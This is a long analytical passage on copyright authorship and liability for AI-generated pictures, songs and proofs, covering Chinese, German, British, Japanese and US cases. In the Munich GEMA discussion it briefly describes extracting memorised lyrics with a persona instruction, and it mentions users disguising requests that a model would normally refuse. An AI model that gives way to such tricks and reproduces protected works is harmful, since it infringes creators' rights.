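The Beijing Internet Court accepted a user as author in *Li v. Liu* (2023), more than two years before the Munich court dismissed the claim over the three logos, though the evidence was not obviously stronger than in the Munich case. Li had used the image model Stable Diffusion to make a photorealistic portrait of a young woman at dusk. He posted it on the social network Xiaohongshu and labelled it as an AI illustration. Liu, a blogger, used it without permission to illustrate a poem, and the copy lacked the watermark with the user's number that Xiaohongshu adds to downloaded pictures. Li asked for an apology and 5,000 yuan. According to The Decoder, the court ordered the apology and awarded him 500 yuan, about $70.

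### How Li made the portrait

Li gave the court a video in which he repeated each step. He downloaded Stable Diffusion in a ready-made package, along with two models that other people had shared, one for realistic Asian faces and the other an add-on named after hanfu, traditional Chinese dress. In his prompt, he asked for an ultra-realistic colour photograph of a "japan idol" with a symmetrical face, black eyes and reddish-brown plaits, taken outdoors at "golden hour" with the grain of old film. In a second, much longer prompt, he listed what he didn't want in the picture, such as bad hands, missing fingers and watermarks.

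He also set 33 refinement steps, a height of 768, a value of 9 for how strictly the picture should follow the prompt, and a seed of 2692150200. After seeing the first picture, he made three changes, one at a time. He set the strength of the hanfu add-on to 0.75, then lowered the seed by one, and then added words to the prompt, including "shy", "coolpose" and "masterpiece". Liu copied the fourth picture.

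The "more than 150 prompts" often credited to Li are individual words and phrases, not separate attempts. He copied about 120 of the roughly 160 terms from a forum. These made up his whole list of things to avoid, except for eight terms such as "painting" and "cartoon". Nobody had edited the list carefully, since "bad hands" appears in it three times.

### Why the court called him the author

Chinese copyright law protects original intellectual achievements in literature, art and science. The court found that Li had provided intellectual input by designing the woman's appearance, choosing and ordering the prompts, setting the parameters and deciding which picture met his expectations.

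The court also required the picture to be original, meaning that a person had made it independently and that it showed their personal expression. The court excluded "mechanical" achievements, where anyone who follows the same formula gets the same result. It considered a generated picture more likely to show personal expression if the request differs from other people's and describes the elements and layout precisely.

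The judges accepted that Stable Diffusion had produced nearly all the lines and colours, but held that Li had designed the figure through his prompts and arranged the layout through his settings. They also found that his adjustments showed aesthetic choice and personal judgement. At the hearing he changed some prompts and settings and got different pictures, which the court took as evidence that the portrait had not been made mechanically.

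This demonstration proved less than the court thought. It showed that the picture depended on what Li entered, but changing only the seed also produces a different picture, and a person who does that hasn't expressed anything. Li would have had better evidence if he had said beforehand what he would change, such as making the pose more confident, and then produced that change several times.

The court also compared image models to cameras. People once needed great skill to record how something looked, and now they can do it with a phone. Copyright still protects a phone picture if it reflects the photographer's original input. The court described technical progress as the gradual outsourcing of human work to machines, and saw no reason to stop applying copyright just because a person has less to do.

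The court then considered whether a person who prompts is like a patron commissioning a painter, a comparison the US Copyright Office uses against such people's claims to authorship. It agreed that a painter who works on commission is normally the creator. But it thought an image model was different, because a painter has a will and puts their own choices into the painting, whereas "at the present stage" a model has no free will and is not a legal person. The court also ruled out the model's designers, because they had no intention of making this picture and their licence claimed no rights in what users generate. That left the person using the tool as the only candidate for authorship.

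Under this argument, the patron comparison depends on whether the painter is an agent. But a person doesn't become an author just because no one else could be the author. Someone who finds driftwood shaped like a heron has no rival for authorship, but didn't shape the wood.

Policy seems to have influenced the result too. The judgment says the central purpose of copyright is to encourage creation, and the presiding judge later said the ruling was meant to encourage people to create with new tools (SCMP, *Why Chinese court's landmark decision recognising copyright AI-generated image benefits creators*). Wan Yong and Li Yalan (2026), in *论人工智能时代著作权法的功能实现*, an article on what copyright is for in the age of AI, object that the law only has to let the AI industry operate normally and needn't give it extra incentives. They also argue that using a machine makes the causal link between a person's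 creative act and the result less direct, and that elaborate instructions don't necessarily make it direct again.

### Can a setting express anything?

In *Diverging International Approaches to the Copyrightability and Authorship of AI-created Works* (2024), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thinks Li's case would probably have ended like *Zarya of the Dawn* if it had been decided under US law. Kristina Kashtanova got no copyright in the individual Midjourney pictures in that work.

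Neither country accepts a machine as an author, and both allow an author to leave the physical work to one. They disagree about whether Li's choices count as expression. The US Copyright Office treats "golden hour" as an idea, and holds that the model supplies the expression when it determines how the light falls across the woman's face. The Beijing court considered Li to be expressing himself when he combined the light with a pose and changed his settings after looking at the result, even though the model drew every line.

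Li's settings gave him very different kinds of influence over the picture, though the court treated them as if they were all alike. He told the judges that he had learned by experiment how a picture's proportions affect what it shows. A ratio of 1:1 tends to give a close-up, 3:2 a half-length portrait and 2:1 a full-length one, while 1:2 may produce two people. Someone who picks the proportions for this reason is framing the picture, roughly as a photographer does by stepping back. A user can also raise or lower the strength of the hanfu add-on and compare the results, although another person trained the model that supplies the effect.

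Changing the seed gave Li no such influence. Lowering it from 2692150200 to 2692150199 produces another picture, but he could not know what the new number would do, so he had no reason to prefer it. The Office's comparison with rolling dice again fits that step well.

A user's choice of setting can count as expression if the user knows roughly what it will do to the picture and chooses it for that effect. By this standard Li contributed something to the framing, light, hair and pose, which portrait photographers also get credit for. However, he named only kinds of light and pose, so his copyright mostly protects details that Stable Diffusion filled in. The ruling was generous to him, perhaps partly because Liu barely contested the point. Liu questioned whether Li had any rights in the picture, but argued mainly that the poem was the real content of the post and that AI pictures are cheap,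 with one seller offering more than 12,000 for 9.9 yuan.

### Later courts want to see the records

Other Chinese courts at first followed Beijing. *Another Chinese court finds that AI-generated images can be protected by copyright* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes a Changshu decision, announced in March 2025, about a picture of half a heart floating on water in front of a city, with its reflection completing the shape. Lin had generated the picture with Midjourney, refined it in Photoshop and registered the copyright. Lin sued two companies that had posted very similar pictures, and won. The work in Photoshop made Lin's claim stronger than Li's.

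The first refusal came the same month, from a court in Zhangjiagang, in the same province. A designer named Feng had used Midjourney to make pictures of transparent children's chairs shaped like butterflies. Technology's Legal Edge's *A Chinese court finds that AI-generated images are not protected by copyright* (2025) quotes the prompt, which asked for a jelly texture, a "cute pink butterfly" shape, a glass texture and a light background. Feng posted the pictures with the prompt in August 2023, hoping a manufacturer would make the chairs. A man named Zhu proposed working together, Feng declined, and the following January Zhu posted a photograph of a similar chair, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Prompt-Generated Images Not Protected by Copyright*. The court held that the pictures were not original enough and, as China Law Insight notes, that the prompts weren't protected either.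 Neither side appealed the ruling.

The Beijing court had said that the more a request differs from other people's, the more personal it is. By that measure, Feng's request was at least as personal as Li's, since far fewer people ask for a jelly chair shaped like a butterfly than for a pretty woman at sunset. But the unusual part of her request was the idea of the chair, which copyright does not protect and which a rival manufacturer would want to copy.

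Feng also had trouble with the evidence because she could not reproduce her pictures, even with identical prompts (PYMNTS, 2025). Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Intellectual Property 2026* that Chinese courts were fairly liberal in 2023 and 2024 but have since generally come to demand records that show individual aesthetic choices and a substantial creative contribution. They say a person who can't reproduce the output from the same prompts has a weaker claim to authorship.

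Reproducing a picture is useful evidence of where it came from. Li could reproduce the portrait because he still had his prompts, settings and seed, which a stranger who had only downloaded it would not have had. But being able to repeat an output doesn't show that the user controlled it, and a user who carefully revised a picture may be unable to reproduce it if the system picked new seeds along the way. Courts should treat a failed attempt to reproduce a picture as a gap in the evidence about who made it, and decide separately which of its features came from the user.

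The Beijing Internet Court itself rejected a claim over a generated picture in September 2025. The defendant said that he or she and the plaintiff, Zhou, had chosen the material and the prompts together. Zhou had no records from the time, so he or she tried to recreate the picture with the same software during the lawsuit. Schwegman Lundberg & Woessner's *Beijing Internet Court requires evidence of creative effort to claim copyright protection* explains that the court dismissed this "after-the-fact simulation" because Zhou had used a function that describes an existing picture, so the words came from the picture and not the other way round. A higher court upheld the decision.

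Li's video was also a reconstruction, so the court had not turned against reconstructions in general. Li's started from the original inputs and led to the disputed picture, which Zhou's could not do. Linklaters' *China documentation of creative processes is crucial to claim copyright in AI* says that the person claiming copyright bears the burden of proof, as with any other work. The judges in Genoa and Beijing had similar doubts about evidence prepared for a lawsuit, although Italian and Chinese law define authorship differently.

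In November 2025 a court in Shanghai's Huangpu district found that six sets of Midjourney prompts written by a cultural company were not themselves protected by copyright. Midjourney had made the prompts public along with the pictures, and the defendant copied them to generate similar pictures. Sookman (2026), in *Copyright in AI prompts*, reports that the court left open the possibility of protecting more elaborate and specific prompts. According to Li and colleagues, the reason for the ruling was that unstructured, list-like prompts are only ideas. Shanghai's high court has since included the ruling in a list of typical cases, according to City News Service's *Shanghai Court Issues Landmark AI Prompt Copyright Ruling*.

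Mazzi (2024), in *Authorship in artificial intelligence-generated works*, compares prompts to recipes. American courts don't protect a list of ingredients and steps, but a recipe with enough literary writing around it may be protected. Li's prompts resembled a list of ingredients, and the Shanghai court would probably have said that they contained only ideas. The two rulings are compatible, since Li relied on his settings and adjustments as well as his prompts. But if the prompts alone express nothing personal, his claim depends mostly on the settings and adjustments, and one of his three adjustments was the new seed.

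A Guangzhou criminal case is easier to accept. The court gave two people eight-month suspended sentences for recording and reselling short dramas that others had made with AI. According to Mondaq's *China court decision on AI copyright creation and copying*, the creators had supplied original scripts and plot outlines as well as detailed prompts. A script supplies part of what the audience hears, so the court could find human expression in the dramas without deciding who authored each image.

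### China's highest court leaves the matter open

On 7 September 2026 China's Supreme People's Court issued 24 articles of guidance on AI disputes. They don't create new law, but lower courts are likely to follow them, as Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*. The guidance contains no rule on whether AI-generated content can have copyright, so it neither confirms nor overrules *Li v. Liu*.

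An Ranran's report for the business outlet Yicai, *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解* (2026), quotes the reasons court officials gave in a commentary. They said that a work must be a human creation, be original and have some form of expression, and that scholars and judges are divided on whether AI-generated content can meet these requirements.

The guidance does settle the parallel question for patents. A person who uses AI to make an invention is the inventor if they contributed creatively to its substantive features. A similar rule for pictures would require courts to identify which visible features came from the user, and would give Li less credit for how many things he typed.

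### Ownership without creation in Britain

Since 1988, Britain has had a rule on whether AI-generated content can have copyright, which the officials overlooked when they remarked that no country had yet made one. Under section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act, if a computer-generated work has no human author, the law treats whoever made the necessary arrangements for it as the author. India has a similar provision, which names as author the person who causes the work to be created.

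A British court would therefore first ask whether the user is the author in the ordinary sense. If not, the user may still own the picture under section 9(3). Marek, who tried forty prompts and kept the heron he liked best, would have a reasonable claim, and so would someone who typed "sunset" once. Neither would have to show that they controlled how the picture looks.

The Act fairly clearly treats this kind of author as a convenient owner rather than a creator. Copyright in a computer-generated work lasts for 50 years from the year in which it was made, not for the author's life plus 70 years. The "author" also has no right to be named or to object to distortions of the work, which are rights that protect an author's personal connection to a work.

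The provider could also be the person who made the arrangements, because it trained the model and runs it. The closest precedent is *Nova Productions v Mazooma Games*, a dispute over a video game based on pool. In 2006 the judge held that a player was not the author of the pictures on the screen, since playing took no artistic skill or labour, and had not made the arrangements for them either. The judge credited the designer, who had devised the look of the game's elements and the rules for combining them. A provider has a weaker claim than this designer, because nobody at the company planned a picture of a heron with a double bass. The user decided to make that picture and worked to get it, so the user seems the better candidate.

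British law also requires an artistic work to be original. Mazzi recounts that judges used to look for skill, labour and judgement, but while Britain was in the EU they adopted the European test of the author's own intellectual creation, and they kept it after Brexit. A work with no human author can hardly pass that test. Mazzi thinks section 9(3) may lead Britain to judge AI-generated works differently from the EU, because the section might otherwise protect almost nothing.

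In a consultation that opened in December 2024, the British government set out options to keep, clarify or remove this protection. It leaned towards removal unless people could show that the protection did some good. Removal would not affect users who contribute enough to be authors in the ordinary sense, but Marek would lose his claim.

### Japan's guidance and the Chiba case

Japan has no special rule of this kind. Its Agency for Cultural Affairs published guidance in March 2024, which The Tokyo Ticker notes does not bind the courts. Under the guidance, copyright normally covers what a person creatively adds to or changes in an AI output. Whether it covers the rest depends on how much the person contributed creatively in each case.

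In the agency's view, detailed instructions support a user's claim if they specify creative expression, but a very long prompt that contains only ideas does not. The number of attempts makes no difference by itself, though repeatedly checking the output and correcting the instructions may help. Choosing among several outputs is not enough by itself. Ines kept changing her instructions in response to what she saw, so under this approach she would have a fair chance even without her sketch, provided the changes concerned the picture's form and not just its theme.

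In November 2025, police in Chiba prefecture, near Tokyo, referred a man to prosecutors on suspicion of copying an AI-generated picture for a book cover without permission. The picture's creator said he had entered more than 20,000 prompts into Stable Diffusion. The police evidently believed that such a picture could be copyrighted, but the referral does not establish that the creator was legally its author. Under the agency's guidance, the number of prompts would not help him. He would need to show how he changed his instructions as he looked at the results, and which parts of the final picture came from those changes.

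## Can a person become responsible for an output by approving it?

In *Li v. Liu*, the Beijing court counted in Li's favour that he had decided which picture met his expectations. Jason Allen goes further in his lawsuit over his Midjourney image. The U.S. Copyright Office quotes him as saying that an author can "select and 'adopt' outcomes entirely out of his control as his own". On this view, people make a result theirs by recognising it as right, keeping it and putting their name to it, whatever produced it.

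A potter seems to become responsible for how her pots turn out by approving them. She can't foresee exactly how a glaze will run in the kiln, but she smashes the pots she dislikes and sells the others under her name, and people regard those pots as her work. The organiser of the jazz evening rejected seven herons and kept the eighth, so perhaps that heron is theirs in the same way. But the potter also shaped the pots and mixed the glaze, so it is hard to tell how much her approval adds to her responsibility.

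### A clap of thunder

Allen's argument goes back to an American case about prints, *Alfred Bell & Co. v. Catalda Fine Arts*. The trial judge's opinion (Smith, 1947) describes eight mezzotints of old masters that a British print dealer had commissioned from three engravers. A mezzotint engraver roughens a metal plate until it would print solid black, then scrapes and polishes it by hand wherever the picture should be lighter. Catalda Fine Arts and a lithography company copied the prints and argued that reproductions of old paintings could not have their own copyright.

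Frank (1951), in *Alfred Bell & Co. Ltd. v. Catalda Fine Arts, Inc.*, ruled against the defendants on appeal. He wrote that a copy of an older work can be original if it differs from that work by more than a trivial variation. The mezzotints met this standard, and there was evidence that the engravers had not intended to imitate the paintings. Frank added that the result would be the same if they had departed from the paintings by accident. Bad eyesight or a clap of thunder might cause a copyist to produce a variation, and the copyist "may adopt it as his and copyright it".

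Suppose an engraver is copying a landscape painting as exactly as she can when thunder makes her hand jump, and her scraper leaves a pale streak across the sky. She decides that it looks like lightning and keeps it. Until then she had no claim to copyright, because she had made every choice to reproduce the painting. On Frank's reasoning she now has a claim that depends entirely on an accident she approved, which strongly supports Allen's case.

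In its January 2026 brief, the Office replies that the passage is dictum, meaning the decision did not depend on it, so other courts needn't follow it. The Office also reads the passage more narrowly than Allen does, taking Frank to mean that a person's own expression is original to them whether or not they intended it, and that nobody becomes the author of someone else's expression by formally adopting it. It argues that a user can't adopt what Midjourney generates, just as a client can't adopt a designer's drawings by approving them and a gardener can't adopt the natural beauty of plants.

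The Office is right about the dictum, but its narrower reading is partly circular. A client can't become the author of a designer's drawings by adopting them, because the designer is already the author. But the Office insists that Midjourney isn't the author of anything, so a user who adopts its picture doesn't take authorship from anyone. The comparison with a gardener is fairer, because plants have no author either.

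The Office also doesn't explain why the streak would be the engraver's own expression. By Davidson's test, she wasn't acting when her hand jumped at the thunder, any more than if someone had jogged her arm. In Frank's example, she made the streak hers by approving it. She looked at it and left it there, though she could have roughened the metal again and scraped the sky as she had planned. So the Office is wrong to treat approval as a formality.

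Even so, the example doesn't extend to a whole generated picture, because the engraver approved only one mark on a plate she was making by hand. Frank's rule may also have a practical reason. He cited *Chamberlin v. Uris*, in which, as the Office notes, the same court doubted that anyone could separate "what is intended and what inadvertent in the work of genius". It makes sense not to try when a person made every mark by hand, but there is much less doubt about what the person intended when a log shows a ten-word prompt and a finished picture.

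Ines is closer to the engraver, because she drew a high horizon for her poster and had the model follow it. If the model gave her line a slight sag and she kept it because it suited the mood, Frank's reasoning would support her claim to the sag. It does little to support a claim by someone who only approved the output. It may also make copyright too easy to get, even for copyists. If a light leak had fogged a corner of one of the Bridgeman transparencies, the photographer could have adopted the fog and held copyright in the damaged copy.

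### Contact sheets, urinals and manuscripts

Photographers who worked on film often chose their pictures from a contact sheet, a single print of every frame on a roll. In Europe that choice can support their claim to authorship, but if a newspaper's picture editor marks the same frame for the same reasons, the photographer, not the editor, is still the author.

A photographer can be the author of a picture without approving it. Garry Winogrand, an American street photographer, left about 2,500 undeveloped rolls of film when he died in 1984. Other people developed them and chose pictures to exhibit. Those pictures are Winogrand's, although he never saw them, because he pointed the camera and pressed the shutter. The curators authored the exhibition, meaning the choice and order of the pictures.

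Marcel Duchamp came closer to making something his own just by choosing it. In 1917 he signed a urinal "R. Mutt", titled it *Fountain* and sent it to a New York exhibition that had promised to show anything its members submitted. The organisers rejected it. *The Blind Man*, a magazine Duchamp ran with two friends, published an unsigned defence. The writer argued that it didn't matter whether Mutt had made the fountain with his own hands, because he had "created a new thought for that object" by choosing it.

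If that is right, Duchamp authored the new thought. The urinal's shape came from its designer, and nobody praises Duchamp for it. A user can make the same kind of gesture with a generated picture, and Allen arguably did when he entered his in a state fair. The gesture may matter to art history, but it doesn't give anyone copyright in the thought.

An editor who picks a manuscript from a pile does not become its author, even if nobody owns it. A publisher can claim copyright in the introduction and illustrations it adds to a novel that is out of copyright, but the Copyright Office requires it to exclude the novel itself from the claim.

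A scholar who edits *Hamlet* has a better claim. Where the early printings differ, the scholar decides which words to print, and these choices shape the text. Lee thinks that selecting or arranging elements nobody owns can be enough for authorship, and notes that Pamela Samuelson favoured a similar rule for computer-generated works in 1986. The rule suits the scholar, who chose the elements that went into a text, but not the organiser, who chose one complete heron out of eight.

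### Answering for what one approves

A person who approves an output becomes answerable for it much more readily than they become its author. The organiser chose to put the poster on the town's website, where visitors would reasonably assume that someone had looked at it and thought it fit to publish.

The illustrator might ask why the organiser published the picture, and they can answer from what they knew and wanted at the time. But if she asks why the heron's neck bends like the one in her print, they can only say that it came out that way and they kept it. This is honest but explains little. Because they published the picture, they have a duty to look for a better explanation by comparing the two birds and perhaps asking the provider. They wouldn't owe her this if they had generated the same heron and deleted it.

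How much a person has to answer for when they approve an output depends on what their approval means to other people. A lawyer who signs a court filing vouches that the cases it cites exist, whereas a café owner who hangs up a landscape vouches for very little. If other people rely on a signature, the person who signed has to answer for the document just as much if they never read it.

Academic conferences have started to write this into their rules. FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, did not let researchers use AI to generate text for its 2026 papers. Under the 2027 rules, described in *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026), they may use it to create content if they disclose this appropriately and "remain fully responsible for the work". An AI system still can't be an author. The named authors answer for the paper, and who wrote each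 sentence matters less.

STOC, a leading conference on the theory of computing, wants authors to show that they can answer for their papers. Its organisers warn in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI tools have made it much easier for people to write papers that solve important open problems they don't understand. The *Call for Papers* requires every listed author to be human and holds each one responsible for the submission. Reviewers see the authors' names, partly because "authors should be willing to stand behind their work".

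Each paper for the 2027 conference also needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require at least one author to appear in it and explain the results, the ideas behind the proofs and the main difficulties. AI may help with the slides but can't give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

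Only one author has to present, so the others may understand very little of the paper. That fits Levy's observation that scientists can already author papers they are not answerable for. A recording is also a limited test, because an author can rehearse an explanation that AI wrote and nobody can interrupt with a question. The organisers were worried about speakers who can't answer basic questions. A short live interview would test for that more directly, but it would take a great deal of reviewers' time, since STOC expected at least 1,200 submissions.

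### Two proofs from November 2026

On 23 November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026). A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Their algorithm finds one in time proportional to the size of the network and without random choices, which researchers had been trying to do for decades. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes their account that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", with "minimal human intellectual intervention". The three then carefully verified the work before simplifying and clarifying it.

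They can therefore answer for whether the algorithm works. They can probably also explain why each step is there, since it is hard to simplify a proof without knowing which parts it needs. They didn't think of the main ideas, but they deserve credit for checking the work, presenting it more clearly, and being open about what they didn't contribute.

The three would have a stronger copyright claim than Allen, because they could own whatever wording in the paper is theirs, even though AI supplied the main ideas. Midjourney supplied the form for Allen's ideas. A mathematician who likewise had the main ideas but left the writing to AI would get most of the credit from colleagues and perhaps no copyright.

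Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, did much more steering when he worked with the company's AI model, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints much of his statement. Alpöge writes that he was combining two quite different ideas that had appeared together in a simplified setting, and that he guided the work to the corresponding situation in the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

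Alpöge gives one of what he says were tens of examples. The argument needed a chain of mathematical transformations called theta lifts, and Claude suggested a chain of length √X for a sum of length X. Alpöge expects this to astonish other mathematicians, but he adds, "And yet, what else could it be?"

No case suits the adoption argument better. Claude's suggestion surprised Alpöge, an expert, who then saw why it had to be right and built it into work he had already begun. But he still calls it Claude's suggestion, and rightly, because recognising a good idea is different from having it. His contribution was to bring the two ideas together and find where they could work. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, argues that AI could not have found the proof without this guidance. Alpöge's statement shows that his guidance shaped the proof,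 which is enough to give him credit, but it can't show that Claude would have failed without his guidance.

Alpöge can also answer for the truth of the theorem, even though he can't have read the whole proof, because a computer can check it. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, rather than as an ordinary paper. By Alpöge's own timeline, he and Claude reached the final result on 16 November. He announced it on the 20th, too soon for anyone to have read every line. The next day, a group of independent mathematicians ran several checkers and confirmed that every step was valid.

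Alpöge can defend the strategy in his own words and the correctness of the result by pointing to the checks. If someone asked him why a particular step deep in the file was there, he might have to work it out or ask Claude. He steered far more than Khanna, Putterman and Song did, yet they can probably explain a larger share of their result. Steering a system is different from understanding what it produces, and a person who has to defend a result needs the understanding more.

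### Approval without understanding

Someone could object that approval means little if the person doesn't understand what they are approving. Mathematics provides an extreme example. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 results from its AI, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that even good approximate solutions to many problems are hard to compute. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* the next day that the proof had a Lean certificate, but that humans had apparently understood almost none of the new proofs. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards proving the conjecture for years, but she found the paper impossible to read without AI help. When she asked an AI model to state what one important component was supposed to do, it had to combine claims from all over the paper to answer.

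A person who put their name to such a paper could say that the theorem was true and show the certificate, but couldn't explain why it was true or which step was new. They would deserve very little credit for approving it. But they would still have chosen to publish, so other people could fairly ask why they had put their name to something they didn't understand.

To understand an output well enough to answer for it, a person needs to know what it claims or shows and what would count as a fault in it. Someone who understands the spanning-tree algorithm, unlike someone who has memorised a script, can say what would go wrong if a step were missing, even one nobody had warned them about. The person also needs to know which parts they have taken on trust, and from whom. They don't need to be able to produce the output themselves, just as a good editor needn't be able to write the novel. Nor do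 they need to have checked everything personally, because then nobody could vouch for the Riemann proof.

Approving a poster requires much less. The organiser had to notice how many legs the heron had and consider how people in the town would take the picture. They also had to know that image models can produce near-copies of existing images. An organiser who knew this could have run a reverse image search before publishing, and could have told the illustrator about it instead of saying only that the heron looked right.

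## Who is liable in law when a prompted output does harm?

A user who claims copyright in a generated picture argues that their prompts determined it. A provider sued over an output that copies a protected work often makes the same argument about its users. The provider could therefore tell the illustrator who recognised her print in the jazz poster that the organiser had made the copy, while the organiser could say that the model had. If liability followed control, users would bear more of it the more they steered. Judges in Munich have come close to adopting that rule, but other areas of law make people liable for outputs they didn't steer at all.

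### Asking for a song by name

GEMA, a German society that manages music rights, sued two companies in the OpenAI group over the lyrics of nine German songs. The Munich Regional Court (Landgericht München I, or LG München I) decided the case on 11 November 2025 and published the judgment as *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* ("unlawful copying through the memorisation of works in and by an AI language model"; LG München I, 2025).

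OpenAI had trained two of ChatGPT's models on the lyrics. GEMA's lawyers got ChatGPT to reproduce them by giving a song's title and asking for its lyrics, and then for the chorus or a particular verse. The chatbot wasn't searching the web, so the words came from the model. For "Es schneit", a children's song about snow, it returned the chorus word for word but made up the verses.

OpenAI argued that users were responsible for any infringement in the outputs. The court disagreed, because OpenAI had chosen the training data, trained the models and designed their architecture, while the prompts were simple and specified no content. German law treats whoever technically brings about a copy as its maker. To decide who that was, the court used the criminal-law concept of *Tatherrschaft*, roughly control over the act. It held that a user who merely sets off the copying by entering a prompt does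 not have this control.

Who counts as the copier can also determine whether anyone broke the law. Germany allows private individuals to make some copies for their own use, but a company can't rely on that exception. If the person asking for the lyrics had counted as the copier, the same copy might have been legal.

The court added that a provider could lose control over the act to a user who *provokes* the output. It gave no example, but the facts suggest that the threshold is high. The court considered the prompts simple even though GEMA's lawyers had made some of their requests through a customised version of ChatGPT, with a standing instruction that it was an expert who knew all song lyrics and could reproduce them correctly and completely.

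### 338 identical prompts

The same chamber considered the question again on 31 July 2026 and ruled against Suno, an American company whose system generates songs (LG München I, 2026). GEMA's staff and lawyers had pasted in a song's original lyrics and added its title and a style. For Alphaville's "Forever Young", the style was "80s, Synth pop, male voices". They specified no melody, harmony or rhythm, but Suno produced recordings in which the court recognised the original music.

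They hadn't always succeeded on the first attempt. They entered one prompt 4 times for "Mambo No. 5" and another 176 times for "Atemlos durch die Nacht", a German pop hit. They made 338 attempts across six songs, using the same prompt for every attempt at a song, and then chose the recording of each song that showed the infringement most blatantly.

Suno called this deliberate steering. It argued that lyrics determine the rhythm and the shape of the melody because they fix the number of syllables and where the stresses fall. It said GEMA had repeatedly refined its input to get an infringing result and, as the user, was solely responsible for it.

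The court replied that repeating a prompt doesn't steer the output. If the prompt and the model stay the same, every attempt draws from the same probability distribution, so the 176th attempt is no more likely to produce the wanted result than the first. The court contrasted this with changing the input several times to push the output in a particular direction. Repeating a prompt therefore doesn't make someone a copier, for the same reason that it doesn't make them an author.

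The reasoning also seems right about the lyrics. GEMA sued over the music, which its prompts had left open. If a songwriter had sued over the words in the same recordings, Suno could have pointed out that the user had typed them all. Courts might then have to divide responsibility feature by feature, as they can with authorship.

GEMA chose the most blatant recordings from about 350 versions of "Atemlos", since Suno returns two for each prompt, and that selection is a fair reason for suspicion. But a model that had not learned a well-known tune would be unlikely to produce it by luck in a few hundred attempts. The court considered it enough that one attempt in 176 might produce a near-copy, because the service had 2.2 million visitors in a single month. The success rate matters more for how much harm Suno did than for whether it infringed.

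Suno also claimed the protection that EU law gives to services that store material supplied by their users. The court refused, treating the recordings as Suno's own content.

Higher courts could still change both results. HLC's *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the first case as pending before the Higher Regional Court in Munich, and the law firm CMS says the Suno judgment is not yet final. The EU's Court of Justice may also limit what providers can blame on their users. In the Gemini case, Advocate General Szpunar advised the court that a chatbot can in some circumstances infringe publishers' rights when it retrieves press articles to answer a user's query (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026).

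### When does a user provoke an output?

The word "provoke" could cover two different kinds of user. One supplies the protected material, for example by uploading a photograph of the illustrator's print and asking for the same bird in two colours. The provider is then much like the owner of a photocopier. The other tricks the model into reproducing something it has memorised, perhaps by disguising a request it would normally refuse. This user is more at fault than someone who asks innocently, but the content still comes from the provider's training.

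LG München I describes steering as guiding the output with evaluative or suggestive instructions, which could fit both users. The provider and the user can both have control, although the court's description of the provider losing it to the user suggests otherwise. German criminal law, where the concept comes from, recognises that several people can commit an offence together, and copyright law can hold more than one person liable for the same infringement. Shared liability would suit the case of the user who tricks a model, because the provider put the material in the model and the user knowingly got it out.

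A user who claims authorship by proving, with sketches and drafts, that they decided how the heron's neck bends has also produced good evidence against themselves if the neck turns out to be a copy. A user whose prompts left the form to the system, like the one who lost the Munich logo case, has a weaker claim to the picture but a better answer to an accusation of copying.

The organiser's prompt mentioned neither the illustrator nor her print. Under the reasoning in the GEMA cases, if the model had memorised the print, the provider would be the one who copied her heron when the model generated it. But the organiser put the poster on the town's website, a separate act of copying and publishing that required no control over the heron's form. In Germany, the illustrator could demand that the organiser take down an infringing picture even if they were not at fault, but she could claim damages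 only if they had been at least negligent. In the United States, not knowing about the print wouldn't excuse the organiser, but it could reduce what they had to pay.

The organiser's best defence would be that nobody copied anything, since two people can draw similar herons independently. That defence is much weaker if the print was in the training data, even though the organiser never saw it.

### Watermarks that nobody asked for

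Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, in London, partly because some generated pictures carried Getty's watermark. On 4 November 2025, in the High Court's *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025), Mrs Justice Joanna Smith found that the company had infringed Getty's trade marks in some instances. Mills (2026), in *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements*, describes this as a liability that providers cannot shift to their users.

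This is an easy case for holding the provider responsible. Someone who asks for a picture of a football match normally does not want another company's name across it, and cannot reliably predict whether it will appear. A provider can remove watermarked pictures from the training data or check the outputs for watermarks. The case would be harder if the user had asked for the watermark, for instance to pass off a fake as a news photograph.

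The judge called her findings "both historic and extremely limited in scope", according to Press Gazette. She could not determine that the infringements were widespread, or that they had continued after version 2 of the model.

The judge refused Stability permission to appeal against the trade mark finding, as Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings* reports. Getty got permission to appeal on whether the model itself is an infringing copy of Getty's photographs, and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026) announced the hearing. Getty had withdrawn its main copyright claims at the end of the trial, so the judge did not decide who would be liable for an output that copied one of its photographs.

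### Who makes the copy in American law?

American courts generally require volitional conduct for direct copyright infringement, meaning the defendant's own act must have caused the copying. The best-known decision is *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings*, from a federal appeals court in 2008. The cable company Cablevision planned a video recorder that would store customers' recordings on its own servers. Customers would choose a programme with their remote control, and the system would record it automatically. Television networks and film studios argued that Cablevision would be making the copies.

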